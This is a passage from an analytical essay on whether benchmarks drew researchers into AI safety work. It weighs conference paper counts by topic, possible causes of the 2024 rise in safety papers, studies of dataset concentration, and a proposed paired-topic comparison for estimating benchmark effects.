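Interpretability is the hardest topic to reconcile with the claim that problems with benchmarks grew faster. One of Hendrycks and Woodside's criticisms of transparency research was that it lacked metrics, which progress in machine learning depends on and which Trojan detection had. They gave transparency one dot for tractability and Trojans two, and wrote that transparency had struggled throughout its existence to find a solid line of attack. Anyone applying the claim in 2022 would have expected adversarial robustness or Trojans to grow fastest. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the conference count from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability passed it in 2023 and now has more than twice as many papers.

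Transparency attracted researchers for other reasons. Companies and hospitals wanted to understand systems they could not otherwise trust, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, had spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject. A problem can evidently attract researchers without a shared benchmark if it is interesting or funded.

A defender of the claim could reply that interpretability leads only because the compilers separated adversarial robustness from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and from safeguards. All three deal with attacks and defenses, which researchers can score by how often an attack succeeds. Red-teaming has 286 papers and safeguards 199, and the three categories together have 783, more than interpretability's 657. The lead in 2023 also can't have been large in absolute terms, since that year's 101 safety papers were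 spread over 17 topics.

The ranking also depends on which papers count as safety research. The conference count leaves out much ordinary robustness research, and robustness ranked above interpretability in the broader map that Toner and Acharya used. Neither ranking shows how fast each topic grew after it got a benchmark.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack. The topic has only 55 papers, even though it consists largely of scored tests. A test can measure a danger without giving outside researchers anything to improve, and Hendrycks and Woodside thought the chance to improve something would attract them.

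### Yearly counts by topic

The best published yearly figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey. It uses keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences, including ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and sorts them into four topics. A paper can count under more than one topic. The last row of the table gives the total number of papers at the three conferences in the conference count, as a rough guide to the field's growth.

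| Topic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 215 | 285 | 276 | 521 | 641 | 3.0-fold |
| Fairness and bias | 150 | 169 | 212 | 408 | 462 | 3.1-fold |
| Transparency and explainability | 189 | 231 | 393 | 355 | 405 | 2.1-fold |
| Privacy and data governance | 150 | 92 (derived) | 213 | 186 | 248 | 1.7-fold |
| All papers at three conferences | 4,674 | 4,998 | 6,619 | 8,905 | 12,249 | 2.6-fold |

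Over the whole period, security and safety grew faster than transparency, as the benchmark claim predicts. The security and safety category includes attacks and defenses, which have the most widely used scores. But it grew only slightly faster than the three conferences themselves. Fairness grew just as fast as security and safety, while privacy and explainability grew much more slowly, though according to Stanford HAI all three lack the standardized data needed to track progress over time.

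Like the conference count, these figures show unusual growth in interpretability in 2023. Transparency papers rose by 70% that year, while security and safety papers fell slightly. In 2024, transparency papers fell by 10% and security and safety papers rose by 89%, so interpretability's lead in growth lasted only a year in these figures. Part of the difference from the conference count must come from the keywords. A paper that traces a calculation through a language model may never use the words "transparency" or "explainable", while older research on explaining a credit decision does, so it counts here.

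The conference count's published data would allow a finer comparison, for example by separating red-teaming from robustness in each year.

### What else could explain the jump in 2024

The number of safety papers in the conference count rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024. If safety papers had only kept their 2023 share of the growing field, there would have been about 136 in 2024, so the field's growth does not explain roughly 234 of them.

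| Possible cause | When papers should increase | Where they should increase most |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | From 2023, at every conference | Work on language models, including fairness |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | From late 2023 | Interpretability and alignment training |
| Company demand | Gradually, as products spread | Alignment training, red-teaming, safeguards |
| Government money | A year or more after the first safety summit | Dangerous capabilities, security |
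| Philanthropic money | A year or more after large grants | Papers that thank the funder |
| New conference subject areas | At once, when a conference adds one | All safety topics, at that conference |
| New benchmarks | After each release | The topic with the benchmark |

Submission dates help separate these explanations. Researchers submit to ICLR in the autumn before the conference, to ICML around January and to NeurIPS in May. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, after the deadline for ICLR 2023 and only about two months before the one for ICML 2023. The jump came in 2024, the first year in which all three conferences could include research begun after ChatGPT's release, as we would expect if the release caused it.

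The growth in fairness papers also supports this explanation. In the Stanford HAI figures, they rose by 92% in 2024, slightly more than papers on security and safety. A jailbreak benchmark or grants for preventing catastrophes would not have caused that increase in research on biased decisions. A new technology that both groups of researchers wanted to study could have increased both kinds of papers.

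Open-weight models probably helped. Meta released Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July, which gave university researchers capable language models they could inspect and retrain. Alignment training, the second-largest topic with 457 papers, depends heavily on such access. But the releases came too late to explain much of interpretability's rise at the 2023 conferences, and researchers had already been able to study smaller open models for years.

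Demand from companies fits the mix of topics. Companies need alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards before they can sell a chatbot, and these topics make up 40% of the safety papers. Demand is harder to connect to the timing, because demand for safer products would not have tripled in a year without the products themselves. Its effect is therefore difficult to separate from the effect of ChatGPT.

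Government money arrived too late to explain the jump. The first international safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after the ICLR 2024 deadline and only about six months before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. That left little time for governments to award grants and even less for researchers to spend them. Philanthropic money started earlier but was too small. Even if all 120 safety papers that credit Open Philanthropy had appeared in 2024, they would account for only about half of the 234.

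Conferences ask authors to assign each paper to a subject area, and a new area for safety could encourage people to submit. The conference count uses titles and abstracts, so a new area could raise it only by changing what people submitted, how they described it or what reviewers accepted. The clearest sign of this would be a sudden rise at one conference, but the three conferences have similar safety shares. However, they may have changed their subject areas at about the same time.

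The release of benchmarks fits the timing of the jump less well than the release of ChatGPT does. HarmBench, which measures how often attacks get harmful answers out of chatbots, and StrongREJECT, a similar test, both appeared in 2024, during the jump and after the deadline for ICLR 2024. Zou and colleagues had published a set of harmful requests along with a new attack in July 2023, early enough to influence many of the 2024 papers. But the attack itself was striking, so any influence is hard to credit to the requests alone. MACHIAVELLI, which scores agents in text-based games for power-seeking and other harmful behavior, came out in 2023, but the conference count has no separate topic for power-seeking.

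### Whether benchmarks draw people or concentrate them

Machine learning as a whole offers better data on what happens after someone releases a benchmark. An article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems makes the case for benchmarks. ImageNet was at the center of the advances in image recognition in the 2010s, and the large collection of software that grew up around it made it increasingly easy to work on. More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a small image collection that robustness researchers also use. But the article also calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

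CIFAR-10 also shows why a dataset can become popular without drawing researchers to its original problem. Its ten categories include frogs, trucks and ships, but many of those 15,000 papers used the images to test some other idea, such as a defense against adversarial examples. Those researchers needed familiar images and had no special interest in recognizing what was in them.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how often researchers borrowed datasets made for other tasks. It followed 133 research tasks from 2015 to 2020 using Papers With Code, a public index of machine learning papers, datasets and results. In the median computer vision task, 71.9% of dataset use was borrowed. Only about 7.5% of image generation papers used a dataset designed for that task. Safety benchmarks built from ImageNet or CIFAR-10 pictures therefore followed a practice that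 was already common in vision research. Language researchers borrowed much less, with a median of 27.4%, which may have made it easier for a new dataset such as TruthfulQA to find users.

Koch and colleagues also measured how unevenly researchers used the datasets in each task, with the Gini coefficient that economists apply to incomes. If dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses, $n$ is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses, then

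$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 when researchers use every dataset equally and close to 1 when nearly all of them use the same one. The median task reached 0.60 in 2020. A task with three datasets would have that score if one accounted for about 73% of uses and the other two for about 13% each. After adjusting for task size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 in five years. Most tasks had more datasets created for them than borrowed from other tasks, but researchers used the new ones less.

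Researchers were therefore concentrating on fewer datasets, and a newly released benchmark faced strong competition. Topics could still have been attracting newcomers, though. If 200 people join a topic and all choose its best-known dataset, concentration rises because of them. Koch and colleagues tracked which datasets papers used, but not what the researchers had worked on before. They also gave a reason to expect newcomers. Once a rich institution pays to collect and label the data, everyone else can take part cheaply.

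Most benchmarks never get that far. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 vision and language benchmarks, also from Papers With Code. Only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The share among all benchmarks must be lower, because the sample excluded those with no reported results. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most-used 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined.

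Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, linked around 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to the people and institutions behind them. Groups that combined several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on a benchmark were the most likely to improve the best score. This fits the idea that benchmarks organize established communities. But a newcomer can join a field without setting a record. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also warned against extending their results beyond the benchmarks they chose, all of which were already popular.

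The effects of benchmarks and funding have also been hard to separate from the start. According to Koch and colleagues, government funders brought benchmarking into machine learning after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a period of low interest and funding, to judge what their grants were achieving. A researcher who took up one of those early tasks may have been drawn by the grant rather than the benchmark.

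### How many safety benchmarks found users

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Its list is a good place to look for researchers whom benchmarks drew into safety work. The review examined what the benchmarks measure but not who uses them, so nobody can yet say how many of the 210 gained users beyond their makers. If safety benchmarks did as well as the vision and language benchmarks that Ott and colleagues studied, about half would have results from at least three points in time, and some of those results would come from the makers.

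The little direct evidence suggests that few safety benchmarks are widely used, at least among companies. Röttger and colleagues had already found that model releases used few of the available safety datasets. In the 2026 AI Index, most entries in the table of safety and responsible AI results were blank. AI News reported that just one of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.5, had results for more than two of the benchmarks in the table, and only GPT-5.2 had a result for StrongREJECT. By contrast, almost all leading developers publish scores for general ability.

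Academic use could be much greater, and paper counts may miss some company use. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a shift in where developers compare models, from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts that highlight selected results. A safety benchmark could influence a company's engineers without producing a conference paper, but that success wouldn't support the claim that safety benchmarks drew mainstream researchers.

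Poor usability probably doesn't explain why so many benchmarks are little used. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of them rely mainly or only on a pass or fail rate and 89% use fixed data, so most are simple in the way Hendrycks and Woodside recommended. Simplicity may be necessary to attract researchers, but it is clearly not enough.

Yu and colleagues also want researchers to recognize known machine learning problems, such as data that changes after training, as safety concerns. They found that work on unfamiliar inputs rarely carries over into safety evaluation. If researchers follow this advice, the number of safety benchmarks and papers will rise partly because existing work has been relabeled. Hendrycks and Woodside similarly hoped in 2022 to steer Trojan research, which few people associated with safety, toward work on existential risk.

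### Why the comparison is not an experiment

People build benchmarks for problems they already understand, rather than choosing problems at random as in an experiment. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, 170 test for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Only two test for risks that nobody had anticipated. A well-understood problem is easier to write papers about, so research on it could grow faster than research on an obscure one even if its benchmark had no effect.

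Popularity has the same effect. Someone deciding where to spend a year collecting data will prefer a topic with many potential users, so a topic that is already growing will attract several people to build benchmarks. The benchmarks then appear partway through the growth and seem to have caused it. RobustBench might give that impression to someone who knew only its release date and the later paper counts.

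A better study would compare pairs of similar topics before and after one of them received a benchmark. The two should have had about the same number of researchers, the same growth and similar funding beforehand. They should also depend equally on language models, so that an event like the release of ChatGPT affects both. If $B$ is the yearly number of entrants to the topic with the benchmark and $C$ the number for the other, the estimated effect is

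$$(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose a topic with a benchmark and a topic without one each had 40 entrants a year before the benchmark's release. Afterward, the first rises to 120 and the second to 90. The first gained 80 and the second gained 50, so the benchmark's estimated effect is 30 extra entrants a year, rather than the 80 that a before-and-after comparison would give. This estimate is trustworthy only if the two topics had been growing in parallel before the release. If the topic with the benchmark had already doubled from 20 to 40 while the other stayed flat, the extra 30 might have come without any benchmark.

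The comparison topic must also be different enough from the benchmarked one that the benchmark doesn't lead researchers to switch. If ten people a year move from the comparison topic to the benchmarked one, the formula gives an effect of 20, because one topic gains ten people and the other loses ten. If both topics are safety problems, safety as a whole has gained nobody. Researchers could detect this by checking which topic each entrant came from.

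Researchers who test this should choose benchmarks from a list made at the time of release, because choosing famous ones afterwards would guarantee a large effect. The 210 benchmarks in the 2026 review are a reasonable starting point, though a review will also miss some that everyone ignored. The count of new researchers should exclude the benchmarks' creators and their coauthors, and it should cover at least three years, because a doctoral student who changes topic may need a year or more to publish.

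Few pairs of problems are similar except that one had a benchmark and the other didn't. In the 2022 ratings, honesty, power-aversion and moral decision-making had the same scores for importance, neglectedness and tractability, so a benchmark for just one of them would have made a fair test. But MACHIAVELLI covers both power-seeking and ethical behavior, and Hendrycks and Woodside already expected interest in honesty to grow.

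A single pair would be weak evidence because topics rise and fall for many reasons. Suppose the difference in growth between paired topics typically varies by 50 percentage points from one pair to the next. A study of 30 pairs would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 26 points. It could detect whether benchmarks substantially speed up recruitment, but would probably miss a boost of 5 or 10 points.
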